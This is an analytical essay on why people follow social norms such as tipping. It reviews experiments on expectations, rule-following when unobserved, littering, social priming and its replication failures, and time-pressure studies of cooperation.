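People can't consider every possible action when they plan. The driver could pay the waiter in foreign coins or leave through the kitchen window, but she is unlikely to think of either. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on which possibilities people think of, and concludes that by default they consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. A norm might therefore influence a decision before the person weighs any options, by keeping some from coming to mind.

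Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that stored values supply a few candidate actions and that planning then chooses among them. They first showed why this would be useful with a simulation in which an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes 1 unit and carrying one out takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action chooses very well but has time to act only once, while one that relies on stored values alone can act 41 times but chooses less well. Unless the stored values matched the current situation perfectly, the most successful agents used them to pick 2 to 12 candidates and evaluated only those.

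To find out whether people do something similar, they asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the situation. The analysis covered 185 people.

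Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. Their suitability was more mixed, with 49% above the midpoint and 33% below. But of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% were below. People mostly thought of foods they liked and then picked one they could eat. They reported their thoughts from memory, which may have been imperfect.

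The habit of thinking of good options seems hard to switch off. In another experiment, which analysed data from 387 people, some participants had to name the dinner they would least want. They were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than people choosing their favourite dinner were to think of one they disliked. This could be partly because people know more foods they like. A version with made-up values for the months of the year avoided that problem and gave similar results, which Morris and colleagues consider preliminary.

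None of these experiments was about norms, and Morris and colleagues list cultural norms among the influences that a complete theory would still have to include. If their account extends to norms, Bicchieri's two routes can be parts of a single decision. The driver may deliberate carefully, but only about whether to leave 18% or 20%, because leaving nothing never occurred to her. Not thinking of that option would be another reason for her to keep tipping abroad. A card machine with a "no tip" button might then stop her tipping at once, although she would also take the button as a sign that other customers leave nothing.

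A serious breach may come to mind because it is so bad. In three of the experiments, participants learned to associate each month with between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. They were more likely to think of high-scoring months, even though the points no longer mattered. But they also thought of the lowest-scoring months more often than would be expected if only a high value made a month come to mind.

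Phillips and Cushman's 2017 research bears more directly on norms. They asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether various events were possible. Some events broke the laws of physics, while others were only immoral or irrational. People who had to answer quickly called immoral acts impossible more often than people who had time to reflect. The effect was similar but smaller for irrational acts. Further experiments found a similar pattern when the question was what someone "could" or "might" do.

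Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people want to be practical and that "practically speaking, you shouldn't be doing immoral or irrational things". Phillips argues similarly in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* that immoral acts are seldom good solutions to people's problems, so ignoring them saves effort. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the basic effect in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected data.

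The result only indirectly supports the idea that morality limits what people consider. Participants judged acts that the researchers described to them, which isn't the same as failing to think of those acts on their own. Not tipping a waiter is also a much milder offence than what most people mean by "immoral", and it may come to mind quite easily.

### No single mechanism

Westra and Andrews doubt that any one of these explanations covers all norms. They complain that theorists usually begin with a favourite psychological ingredient, such as a represented rule, an intrinsic motive or a belief about what others expect, and then count behaviour as norm-following only if it has that ingredient. This makes some disputes impossible to settle by experiment. For example, researchers who disagree about whether chimpanzees have norms may just be requiring different ingredients.

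Westra and Andrews prefer to start with behaviour. They define a **normative regularity** as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community", meaning that people usually act in a certain way and others' responses encourage it. Researchers can then investigate what keeps each pattern going. Westra and Andrews expect the answer to differ between norms and between people.

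Two of their examples can be explained with very little psychology. On an escalator where everyone else walks, someone who stands still gets jostled, and after a while she walks too. She needs only a stored value for walking, with no rule and no beliefs about what others think. At a ski resort, most people keep to the marked runs because the runs are smooth and lead to the chairlift and the car park. The ski patrol will scold anyone who goes out of bounds, but many skiers would comply without learning there was a rule.

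Other norms require more thought. Travellers look up the local tipping custom in a guidebook, and someone who notices her companions' displeasure may work out that she has broken a rule she didn't know about. On this view, Bicchieri's account describes one of several ways people learn and follow norms. Bicchieri could accept much of this, because her definition covers only norms that people follow conditionally.

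One testable consequence of pluralism is that a norm should be more robust when people follow it for different reasons. Suppose 100 customers tip, 40 from habit, 30 because they expect others to tip and 30 because they are afraid of the waiter. If a newspaper convincingly reports that most people have stopped tipping, perhaps only 30 of them will stop at first. If all 100 had relied on their expectations, the custom could collapse within days. A campaign that ends one harmful practice by changing expectations may therefore have little effect on another that people follow for other reasons.

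The drawback of this flexibility is that the definition is very broad and far from what most people mean by a norm. Mormon crickets that run short of protein and salt form marching bands up to 10 kilometres long, in which each cricket tries to eat the one in front and flees from the one behind. Any cricket that stops risks being eaten, so the march counts as a normative regularity. Westra and Andrews accept this, and suggest that some human norms, such as the one on the escalator, may work in a similar way. Their definition also leaves out norms that nobody follows, such as the guilty swimmers' rule against urinating in the pool.

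Pluralism also yields few general predictions, as Westra and Andrews admit. They contrast their view with a weaker pluralism, in which the various mechanisms evolved to work together as one system, and which they think Kelly and Davis could accept. That view should at least have implications for how people process information about norms and for when the system evolved. But if any mechanism can support any norm, almost no result would count against their theory unless researchers said in advance which mechanism to expect.

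Westra and Andrews argue that psychologists should keep the concept of a social norm even if norms have no psychology in common. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which is worth recognising because it helps us predict what will happen, even if we don't know what produces it. It helps a visitor to know that people in a certain country queue, whatever makes them do it. Researchers who want a narrower category can still divide norms by behaviour, for example by whether people keep conforming after enforcement stops. A pedestrian who waits for the signal on an empty road seems to be following a norm that persists without enforcement, but we can't tell from her behaviour whether she waits from habit, out of respect for the rule or because she thinks other people would wait.

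## Does compliance depend on what people expect of each other?

To find out why a pedestrian waits at an empty road, a researcher has to do more than watch her. The researcher can ask what she thinks other people do and approve of, change one of those beliefs, and see whether she still waits. If Bicchieri's definition describes her, she will no longer want to wait once she stops believing either that others wait or that they approve of waiting, whereas she will keep waiting if she follows the rule for its own sake.

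### Measuring what people expect

Researchers usually measure expectations by paying people for accurate guesses. To measure an empirical expectation, an experimenter might ask what percentage of the other players cooperated and pay €5 for an answer within five percentage points of the truth.

Normative expectations are harder to measure, because nobody can check a guess about other people's opinions until those people have stated them. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao therefore first ask participants what they think one ought to do, then pay them if they correctly guess which opinion was most common.

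Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a one-step method that the economists Krupka and Weber proposed in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate various actions in a dictator game are, and they earn money only if their rating matches that of most other participants. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects the others to call it inappropriate, does best to call it inappropriate too. Krupka and Weber used these ratings to predict what other people did in several versions of the game.

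Krupka and Weber's ratings measure what people think others will call appropriate, but not whether anybody thinks it is. In Bicchieri's example of the women who privately dislike the veil, every woman could earn the money by rating an uncovered head as inappropriate. Bicchieri and Xiao's two-step method would expose the women's mistake about each other if they gave honest opinions at the first step. But an experimenter can't check an opinion, and people may say what sounds respectable. If they do, an accurate guess shows only what others claim to approve of. *Measuring Norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) examines this threat to the method.

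Even a perfect measurement of expectations wouldn't prove that they cause behaviour, since people's own inclinations may shape what they expect of others. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2013), in *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games*, classified dictators as selfish, competitive, averse to inequality or keen to maximise the combined payoff. A dictator's type was clearly related to what she believed other dictators did. A selfish dictator may expect selfishness because she is selfish herself.

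Sometimes what people expect is unrelated to what they do. *Expected Behavior in the Dictator Game* (Brañas-Garza, 2009) reports a field experiment in Baja California in which 45% of dictators predicted a gift of nothing and 40% predicted an equal split. Their predictions were uncorrelated with their own choices.

Measuring expectations is especially useful when more than one norm might apply. In 2010, Xiao and Bicchieri had people play a trust game in which an investor could send money to a trustee, who could then send some back. Most trustees returned something when both players started with the same amount, but most returned nothing when the investor started with twice as much as the trustee.

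The second group of trustees apparently followed a norm of equality, although it was also the norm that paid them best. The investor's payment had already left the two players with equal amounts, so returning any of it would have made them unequal again. Investors correctly expected to get less back in this version, and in a follow-up study by Bicchieri and Mercier, outsiders judged it more appropriate for trustees to keep the money. Someone who saw only the payments might instead conclude that the trustees had broken a norm of reciprocity.

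### When people do one thing and approve of another

In *Do the Right Thing* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao tried to change people's expectations as well as measure them. Before dividing the money, some dictators learned that most participants in another session had made generous offers, and others learned that most had made selfish ones. In two further groups, dictators learned what most earlier participants had said one ought to do: be generous in one group, be selfish in the other. The remaining groups received information about both what participants had done and what they had said one ought to do.

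When the messages didn't conflict, both kinds of information significantly affected what dictators expected and how much they gave. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about behaviour made a difference. In Bicchieri and Xiao's analysis of the dictators' own expectations, what dictators expected other dictators to do likewise predicted their choices, while what they thought other dictators approved of added nothing significant.

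Bicchieri and Sontuoso conclude that people who see others breaking a norm no longer feel bound by it. The definition predicts this, since a conditional follower complies only if she expects others to follow the norm and to think people should follow it. It also predicts that she will stop giving if she learns that others give generously but think selfishness is right. If she keeps giving because only others' behaviour matters to her when it conflicts with their beliefs, she is following only a descriptive norm.

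Bicchieri could reply that the dictators didn't believe what they read about other people's opinions. People can state an opinion without giving up any money, whereas the earlier participants gave away real money. A dictator who learned that most people gave generously might assume that they approved of giving, whatever they said.

There is some evidence that information about behaviour changes normative expectations too. In a separate study of 490 people by Gächter and colleagues, participants who saw others break the rule considered breaking it less inappropriate, although they considered following it just as appropriate as before. So news of selfish behaviour in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment may have weakened both empirical and normative expectations, which would make the empirical expectation look more powerful than it is.

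The experiment also measured what dictators thought other dictators approved of, but not what they thought recipients felt entitled to, which a dictator might care about more.

Other studies suggest that normative expectations can influence people when nothing contradicts them. Schram and Charness (2015) told dictators what a group of uninvolved people thought they ought to do, and this affected their choices. But in a public goods experiment by Reuben and Riedl (2013), every group without punishment drifted towards contributing nothing, even though outsiders had definite views about what members ought to contribute. (Those views also conflicted with one another, which can't have helped.)

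People seem to value information about others' behaviour and information about their opinions equally. In *Words or deeds*, Xiao and Bicchieri (2012) let dictators choose which to learn. When the information was free, most wanted some, and they were equally likely to choose either kind. When it had even a very small price, more than 80% did without. Perhaps they were already confident about what others did and thought, or preferred not to find out that they ought to give more.

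### Complying when nobody can tell

Bicchieri argues that some people comply because they accept others' expectations as legitimate. If so, they should comply even when nobody could detect a breach.

In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) tested the effect of concealment with a modified ultimatum game. The proposer could offer an equal split of $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or flip a coin to choose between the two. Most players believed that most others considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair. Of these two options, the coin flip was more attractive to the proposer because she would get $6.50 on average if the responder accepted.

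Everyone played three versions of the game:

| What the responder knew | What proposers did |
|---|---|
| That the coin was an option, and whether the proposer had used it | They chose the coin more often than in either of the other versions |
| Nothing about the coin | They chose the equal split considerably more often than the coin |
| That the coin was an option, but not whether the proposer had used it | They chose $8 for themselves more often than anything else |

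Proposers clearly considered what the responder knew and could reasonably expect, but a selfish proposer would have done much the same. If the responder has never heard of the coin, an offer of $2 looks greedy and he may refuse it. If he knows about the coin but can't see whether the proposer used it, she can take $8 and hope he blames bad luck. The players seem to have shared a view of what was fair, but many proposers followed it only when they had to.

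In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, Bicchieri and Chavez distinguish two ways of escaping a norm. In norm evasion, someone deliberately breaks it in private, as the proposers did when they hid behind the coin. In norm manipulation, someone picks the interpretation that suits them best. Bicchieri and Chavez found that manipulation was associated with self-serving beliefs about fairness. If people adjust their beliefs to suit themselves, some of the expectations they report will be excuses for what they wanted to do anyway.

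Children play the coin game differently. In *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*, Castelli, Massaro and colleagues (2014) tested children aged eight to ten. As proposers, the children favoured themselves only when they clearly knew more than the responder. As responders, they judged the coin toss a fair procedure but still rejected low offers that resulted from it. Their ability to work out what other people think had no effect on their decisions, which is a little surprising if compliance depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs.

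Compliance may not improve even when everyone knows what others think is fair. Earlier experiments suggested that announcing a norm publicly increases compliance more than telling people privately. But Luckner, Álvarez-Benjumea and colleagues (2025) report in *When Public Information Backfires* that public information can be counterproductive in heterogeneous groups.

In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) tried to separate the wish to meet other people's expectations from the wish to look good. They ran a trust game with 318 students in Rome. If the investor stayed out, both players got €5. If she entered, the trustee could either keep €14 and leave her with nothing, or roll a die, which gave him €10 and gave her a five-in-six chance of €12. She would later learn which option he had chosen.

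In two of the three main treatments, a trustee could also secretly take €13, leaving the investor with nothing and letting her believe that he had rolled the die and been unlucky. A trustee who cares only about the investor's opinion of him should take the money, while one who wants to do what she is entitled to expect should still roll. Trustees in two of the treatments could also send the investor a message before she decided whether to invest.

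| Treatment | Rolled the die | Used the secret option | Openly kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, no secret option | 54% (21 of 39) | n/a | 46% (18) |
| Messages and secret option | 33% (13 of 40) | 20% (8) | 48% (19) |
| Secret option, no messages | 18% (7 of 40) | 23% (9) | 60% (24) |

When Andrighetto and colleagues added the secret option to the game with messages, the share of trustees who openly kept the money barely changed. This suggests that the trustees who chose it would otherwise have rolled the die, and so cared mainly about their image. A third of trustees still rolled, even though they could have cheated without the investor knowing.

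To find out why, Andrighetto and colleagues paid trustees for accurate guesses about what the investors and the other trustees thought. In the treatment with messages and the secret option, trustees were somewhat more likely to roll if they thought more investors felt entitled to it (a correlation of 0.29) or more of the other trustees thought trustees ought to (0.33). Beliefs about what investors predicted did not show this relationship (−0.11). The researchers conclude that when nobody is watching, people comply because they think others' normative expectations are legitimate.

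The evidence for this conclusion is weak. It comes from 40 trustees, of whom 13 rolled, and only the second of the two positive correlations is significant at the usual 5% level. A trustee's personal view of what he ought to do was about as closely related to rolling (0.29), so these trustees may have been following their own consciences. They also made their guesses after choosing, when they had a reason to report beliefs that justified their choice. The pattern reversed in the treatment without a secret option, where rolling was strongly related to what trustees thought investors predicted (0.49) but not significantly to normative expectations.

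Kindness is another possible explanation. Compared with the secret option, rolling cost a trustee €3 and gave the investor an average of €10, so even a moderately kind trustee could have thought it worthwhile. Trustees were also more likely to roll if they had promised to, and some people keep promises whatever others expect. The experiment is good evidence that some people comply when they could cheat unseen, but it doesn't establish that normative expectations are the reason.

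### Following a pointless rule alone

Gächter and colleagues used a simpler version of a traffic-light task that the economists Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced. Jumping the light affects nobody, so the task rules out kindness, as well as fear of discovery, as a reason to wait. Most participants were Americans working online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each started with $1 and lost 5 cents every second, and the light turned green after 12 seconds.

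Of the people who only read the instructions, 70.0% waited, compared with 57.8% of those who first had to answer questions about how much waiting would cost them. A traffic light might have reminded people of real roads, so Gächter and colleagues also ran a version with a grey area and a cross, in which the rule was to wait until the cross disappeared. In that version, 59.7% of 1,251 participants still waited.

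Other researchers have found similar rates:

- 52.7% among 10- to 20-year-olds in a Berlin laboratory
- 58% among 363 Americans on another online platform
- 55% among 192 people in Sweden
- 56% among 1,138 people in five countries, in a task where the rule was to put balls in a blue bucket although a yellow one paid more

In another study with the buckets, the same people took part twice, a month apart. They followed the rule 60.8% of the time in the first session and 62.2% in the second, and individuals tended to behave the same way both times. So the basic finding doesn't seem to depend on one online population or one peculiar task.

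But people who are alone can still have expectations. Gächter and colleagues used an established method of paid guesses to ask 99 people who hadn't done the task how most others would judge waiting. Nearly 80% thought others would consider it very appropriate. Another 95 people guessed what percentage of participants had waited, and their median guess was 60%.

To see whether such beliefs affect behaviour, they had 158 people decide whether to wait in each of five situations, which differed in how many others disapproved of jumping the light. Another 159 people did the same for different numbers of others who waited. The two groups responded in much the same way:

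| | When disapproval varied | When others' behaviour varied |
|---|---|---|
| Share who waited in the lowest situation (0–20% of others) | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Share who waited in the highest situation (81–100% of others) | 56% | 56% |
| Always waited | 19% | 20% |
| Never waited | 29% | 34% |
| Waited only above some threshold | 30% | 31% |
| Followed no consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

Raising either expectation from the lowest level to the highest therefore increased compliance by 21 to 28 percentage points. When Gächter and colleagues combined these results with those of a later repetition, the increases were 20 points for expected disapproval and 23 for expected behaviour, and the margins of error overlapped.

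The results for disapproval bear on the dispute over whether people follow norms for their own sake. Someone who waits only out of respect for the rule has no reason to care whether others disapprove, yet many participants did care. But some may have inferred that if few people disapproved of jumping the light, few people waited.

Answering for five situations in a row might also encourage people to treat the percentages as important. So in a further experiment, Gächter and colleagues had 7,312 people do the task a second time while one to six other circles moved on the screen, repeating the moves of earlier participants. A comparison group did the task alone again, and 77.2% of them waited.

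Compliance did not change significantly when people watched others who all waited. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six others jumped the light, compliance fell to 55%. People who had watched others break the rule were also more likely to break it once they were alone again. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, found that rule-breaking spread in the same way in a new task with strong incentives to break the rule.

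Breaches therefore spread, but more than half of the participants waited even when they saw everyone else jump the light. Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule unconditionally, which they treat as evidence of intrinsic respect for rules. Between 55% and 58% of comparable participants waited, so perhaps two fifths of those who waited would have done so whatever they believed about others.

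That estimate may be too high, because each participant considered only one kind of expectation. A woman who waits no matter how few others do may be waiting because she thinks people would disapprove if she didn't. She would count as unconditional in that half of the study, but her compliance would depend on a normative expectation.

Participants can also comply regardless of other people's behaviour for reasons that have nothing to do with respect for the rule. In a later version, participants who broke the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross and had a 90% chance of losing all their money. The share of people who complied whatever they believed about others rose from about 27% to 57%. Many of them presumably wanted to protect the donation or their own money. The original task had no charity or penalty, but people may still have wanted to please the experimenter.

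Gächter and colleagues accept that the experimenter's authority may have influenced people. They argue that this is not a flaw, because any rule demands certain behaviour and they wanted to know how people respond to such demands. That is a reasonable defence for a study of rules in general, but social norms are informal, and usually no one in authority announces them. The task also isn't a mixed-motive game, because nobody gains when a participant waits. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people treat explicit instructions than about why they follow social norms such as tipping.

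### Which expectations matter, and to whom

Empirical expectations seem to affect compliance more than normative ones when the two conflict, though normative expectations have almost as large an effect when people consider each kind separately. A campaign that tells people "everyone thinks you should" is therefore likely to do little good if they can see that hardly anyone does. Empirical expectations also matter more when they are disappointed than when they are met, since one person who jumps the light reduces compliance while six who wait hardly increase it.

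These averages describe few individuals well. In the traffic-light task, only about three people in ten made their waiting depend on whether enough others waited or approved, so a change in expectations would probably influence mainly them. Other people respond to being seen, as did the trustees in Rome who cheated only when they could hide it.

About half of the participants in the traffic-light task were "angels and devils" who ignore expectations, a group Bicchieri takes to be rare. Roughly 20% always waited (the angels) and 30% never did (the devils). An arbitrary rule probably has more devils than a norm of fairness or mutual help, because breaking it hurts nobody. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that most people are conditional followers of every rule they know.

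A minority of unconditional followers is no problem for the definition, which requires only that there are enough conditional ones, but it does affect what happens when people start breaking a norm. Suppose that participants in the traffic-light task learned after each round how many had waited, and that they responded as the average participant did in the study. Drawing a straight line between the lowest and highest figures gives a rough rule:

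*percentage who wait next time = 25 + 0.34 × percentage who waited last time*

Starting from 58%, compliance would fall to about 45%, then to 40%, and settle at about 38%. People whose compliance depends on others' behaviour would make the initial decline worse, but those who wait regardless would keep compliance from reaching zero. This is only an illustration, since nobody in the study received such news repeatedly.

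People who respond to one expectation but not the other are harder to reconcile with the definition. A dictator who gives because others give, even if they see no obligation to, isn't following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Someone who waits at a red light because others would disapprove, however many of them run it, isn't following one either. Yet both would look like conditional followers in an experiment that varied only the expectation they respond to.

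To identify people who comply only when they hold both expectations, a researcher would have to vary both for the same person. Bicchieri and Xiao varied both, but each dictator saw only one combination of messages. Gächter and colleagues observed each person in several situations, but varied only one expectation at a time. The two studies provide strong evidence that expectations affect compliance, but weaker evidence that people need both.

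## Do cues produce compliance without deliberation?

Evidence that people's expectations affect compliance does not show how they decide whether to comply. In *Habits of the Mind*, Bicchieri claims that cues change which norm people follow, and that people then comply without consciously weighing their options. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Litter on the floor

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) proposed in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that a norm influences people mainly when their attention is on it, which would explain why norms seem to govern behaviour only on some occasions. To test this, they gave people a piece of paper that nobody would want to keep and watched whether they dropped it.

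In a hospital car park, 139 visitors returned to find a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish. On the way, each visitor passed a stranger working for the researchers, who either dropped a handbill or just walked by.

| Share of visitors who littered | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger walked by | 14% | 32% |
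| Stranger dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

Visitors who saw the stranger litter were less likely to litter on the clean floor than those who did not (6% versus 14%), and more likely to litter on the littered floor (54% versus 32%). Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two floors grew from 18 percentage points to 48. Copying the stranger would have increased littering on both floors. Instead, his littering seems to have made visitors look at the floor, and they then did what most people appeared to have done there.

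The fall in littering on the clean floor led to the odd prediction that a single piece of rubbish should reduce littering, because it draws attention to how clean everything else is. At an amusement park, 358 visitors received a handbill just before they turned onto a path with between 0 and 16 handbills on the ground. On the clean path 18% of them littered, compared with 10% when there was one handbill and about 40% on the most littered paths. In a women's dormitory, 484 residents found a flyer in their mailboxes. When the floor was clean, 10.7% dropped the flyer, compared with 26.7% when the floor was dirty and 3.6% when the only litter was a hollowed-out piece of watermelon.

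Bicchieri has described these results in two ways. In her 2006 book, she reported no significant difference between a spotless floor and one with a single piece of litter, but in a 2018 essay, she and McNally treated the single piece as the strongest cue. Each description fits one of the experiments, since the difference was not significant at the park but was significant at the dormitory, where more people took part and the watermelon was easy to notice.

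Swept-up litter can also suggest that people disapprove of littering. One windy day in the car park, the rubbish blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody littered after seeing the stranger drop his handbill. Cialdini and colleagues repeated the experiment with 127 visitors, and for some of them swept the rubbish into three piles. When the stranger just walked by, it made little difference whether the rubbish was in piles (29% littered) or scattered (33%). When he dropped a handbill, 18% littered if the rubbish was in piles and 45% if it was scattered.

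Visitors may have just thought worse of a man who littered a swept floor and not wanted to be like him, so Cialdini and colleagues ran another experiment without a stranger. They left flyers on cars outside a library, each with a message about littering, recycling, saving energy, voting or something unrelated to norms. Students had rated how closely each norm was related to the one against littering. The closer the relation, the fewer drivers dropped the flyer. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reported three more experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something had focused their attention on norms.

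The watermelon result has not replicated as well. In *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) ran two preregistered field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 participants in total. People again littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. But they littered more in places with a single piece of litter than in clean ones, and about as much as in fully littered places. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1990 experiments.

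The follow-up experiment by Bergquist and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that activating a norm leads people to follow it. Compared with a clean setting, a single piece of litter made the norm against littering more salient and strengthened the impression that other people didn't litter. If that were enough to make people comply, people in the field experiments should have littered less. Bergquist and colleagues suggest that the norm of disapproval weakens as litter builds up. This would fit Bicchieri's definition, because a conditional follower also needs to believe that others think she should comply. But it would mean that litter affects people more by giving them evidence about others than by reminding them of a norm.

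What people see on the floor affects whether they litter, although the effect of a single piece of litter is in doubt. These studies don't show whether people thought about it first. The experimenters didn't rush or distract the participants. Visitors to the amusement park carried the handbill along a path of about 55 metres, which gave them enough time to decide that one more piece wouldn't matter. Drawing attention to a norm could even work by making people think about it consciously. Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003), in *The Silence of the Library*, consider this likely for the watermelon, and they leave open whether people were aware of the norm when the floor was just clean or dirty.

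### Speaking quietly outside the library

Aarts and Dijksterhuis wanted to show that surroundings can trigger normative behaviour automatically. They had 69 students look at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and learned that they would visit it after the experiment. Another saw the same picture but expected no visit, and a third saw an empty railway platform and expected to go there. The students then read ten words aloud into a microphone, supposedly to help design new communication systems.

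Students who expected to visit the library spoke at an average of 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.6 for those who had only looked at the picture and 84.5 for those who expected to visit the station. The difference is small, less than half the gap between men and women in the same experiment. When the researchers asked afterwards, the students were not aware that the picture might have affected how they spoke.

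An earlier experiment with 50 students tested whether the picture brought silence to mind. The students decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, while the other two groups took 568 and 578. The three groups did not differ significantly in speed on unrelated words. In a third experiment, students ate a crumbly biscuit after seeing a picture of an exclusive restaurant. The picture made them eat more neatly only if they already strongly associated such restaurants with good manners.

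If these results are right, they are better evidence of automatic behaviour than anything in the littering studies. A student alone in a cubicle has no obvious reason to lower her voice, so it is hard to see how conscious weighing would have led her to do it. But she isn't really complying with a norm either, because the rule about libraries doesn't apply in the cubicle and nobody there expects her to be quiet. The picture would have produced the behaviour without the expectations that are supposed to support it, so the behaviour looks more like the result of a learned association than of a conditional preference.

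Aarts and Dijksterhuis connected silence with expectations in a preliminary survey of 66 students. Students who believed that people important to them wanted them to be quiet in libraries were more likely to say that they were quiet there (a correlation of 0.37). Their beliefs about what most other visitors did had no significant effect once the analysis included the first belief. But the survey relied on self-reports, and the students had time to think about their answers.

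### Can other researchers reproduce priming?

The experiments on voices and biscuits belong to research on *social priming*, the idea that incidental exposure to a cue can change how people think or behave. Other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce many of the best-known results in this field.

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 attempts to repeat 49 priming results with methods as close as possible to the originals. When the team included at least one of the original authors, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did. The average effect in those 52 attempts was 0.002 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 in the original studies. The replications had an average of 434 participants and the originals had 63, so small samples are unlikely to explain the failures.

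Social priming still has defenders. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined the results of 351 studies and concluded that the effect is real and survives the best available corrections for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction is perfect and that how well one works depends on the amount of bias. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a blog post criticising Dai and colleagues' analysis, likewise argues that an effect can look robust when it isn't if researchers run many small studies and publish only the successful ones. The independent replications deserve more weight, because researchers who repeat a fixed procedure have less freedom to choose the version that works.

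The library experiment has some of the features that make priming results suspect, with about 23 students in each group and main results that were only just significant. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* describes nine experiments that did not reproduce another of Dijksterhuis's findings, that people do better on an intelligence test after thinking about professors than about football hooligans. Joly and Stapel (2009), in *Staff, miter, book, share*, proposed that the belongings of Saint Nicholas bring a norm of sharing to mind in Dutch children, but the journal retracted the paper. None of this proves that the library result is false, but we shouldn't rely on it without a successful independent replication.

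If priming depends on contextual details that other teams fail to reproduce, as some researchers argue, it couldn't explain why so many diners reliably leave a tip. More than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the effect would have to be very delicate.

The failures count less against other parts of script theory. Bicchieri's driver knows that she is in a restaurant, whereas social priming usually involves cues that people hardly notice or don't connect with what they do next. The evidence on related words such as "nurse" and "doctor" also makes it reasonable to think that familiar surroundings bring related ideas to mind. But there is no good evidence that these ideas then lead to compliance without any decision.

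### Naming a game

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had Stanford students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter announced it as either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game, so players could hardly miss the name. (Players chose whether to cooperate or defect, although Bicchieri and McNally describe it as a dictator game.) In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game.

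Acquaintances of the students had picked out some as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect. These predictions did not match who cooperated, and the acquaintances greatly underestimated the effect of the name. An experiment with Israeli pilots produced similar results.

This is strong evidence that a cue can change what people do while the payoffs stay the same. But a player who hears "Wall Street" may consciously conclude that her partner will act selfishly, and defect to avoid being the only one who cooperates.

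Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tested whether a game's name changes what players want or what they expect of each other. In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), they called a prisoner's dilemma either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. When both players chose at the same time, more of them cooperated in the Community Game. The difference disappeared when players chose one after the other or when only one player had a choice. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name affects players' beliefs about each other, not their desire to cooperate.

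Their result fits part of Bicchieri's account. A conditional cooperator needs to predict what her partner will do, and the name helps her do that, but she no longer needs it once she has seen his move. However, a name that activates a norm of cooperation should also make her think that he is entitled to her cooperation. The name should then affect her choice even after she has seen him cooperate, and there was no sign that it did.

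### Making people decide quickly

Experimenters can test the role of deliberation more directly by making it harder for people to deliberate. They may give people only a few seconds to decide, or have them remember a long number while they choose. The second method is called *mental load*, because remembering the number uses attention that people would need to weigh their options.

If Bicchieri is right that deliberation often reduces compliance among anonymous people, those who have to decide quickly should cooperate more than those who have time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). In one experiment, groups of four played an anonymous public goods game. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. The players who decided quickly contributed more.

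Rand and colleagues explained this much as Bicchieri had explained default rules in the 1990s. People bring a habit of cooperating from everyday life into the laboratory, where those who stop to think may realise that they can safely keep their money.

But the analysis left out everyone who missed the deadline or didn't wait long enough. This can create a difference even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose that in each group, half the people decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%. Each group then contributes 60% on average. If the experimenter leaves out the slow half of the hurried group, that group's average rises to 70%. In the other group, the quick people can wait, so everyone stays in and the average is still 60%. Time pressure then appears to raise contributions by 10 percentage points.

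In 2017, a *Registered Replication Report* presented results from 21 laboratories that had repeated the experiment. When the analysis excluded players who had broken the time rules, hurried players contributed 10.4 percentage points more than those who had to wait, but when it included everyone, they contributed 0.4 points less. Most of the original effect therefore seems to have come from excluding those players.

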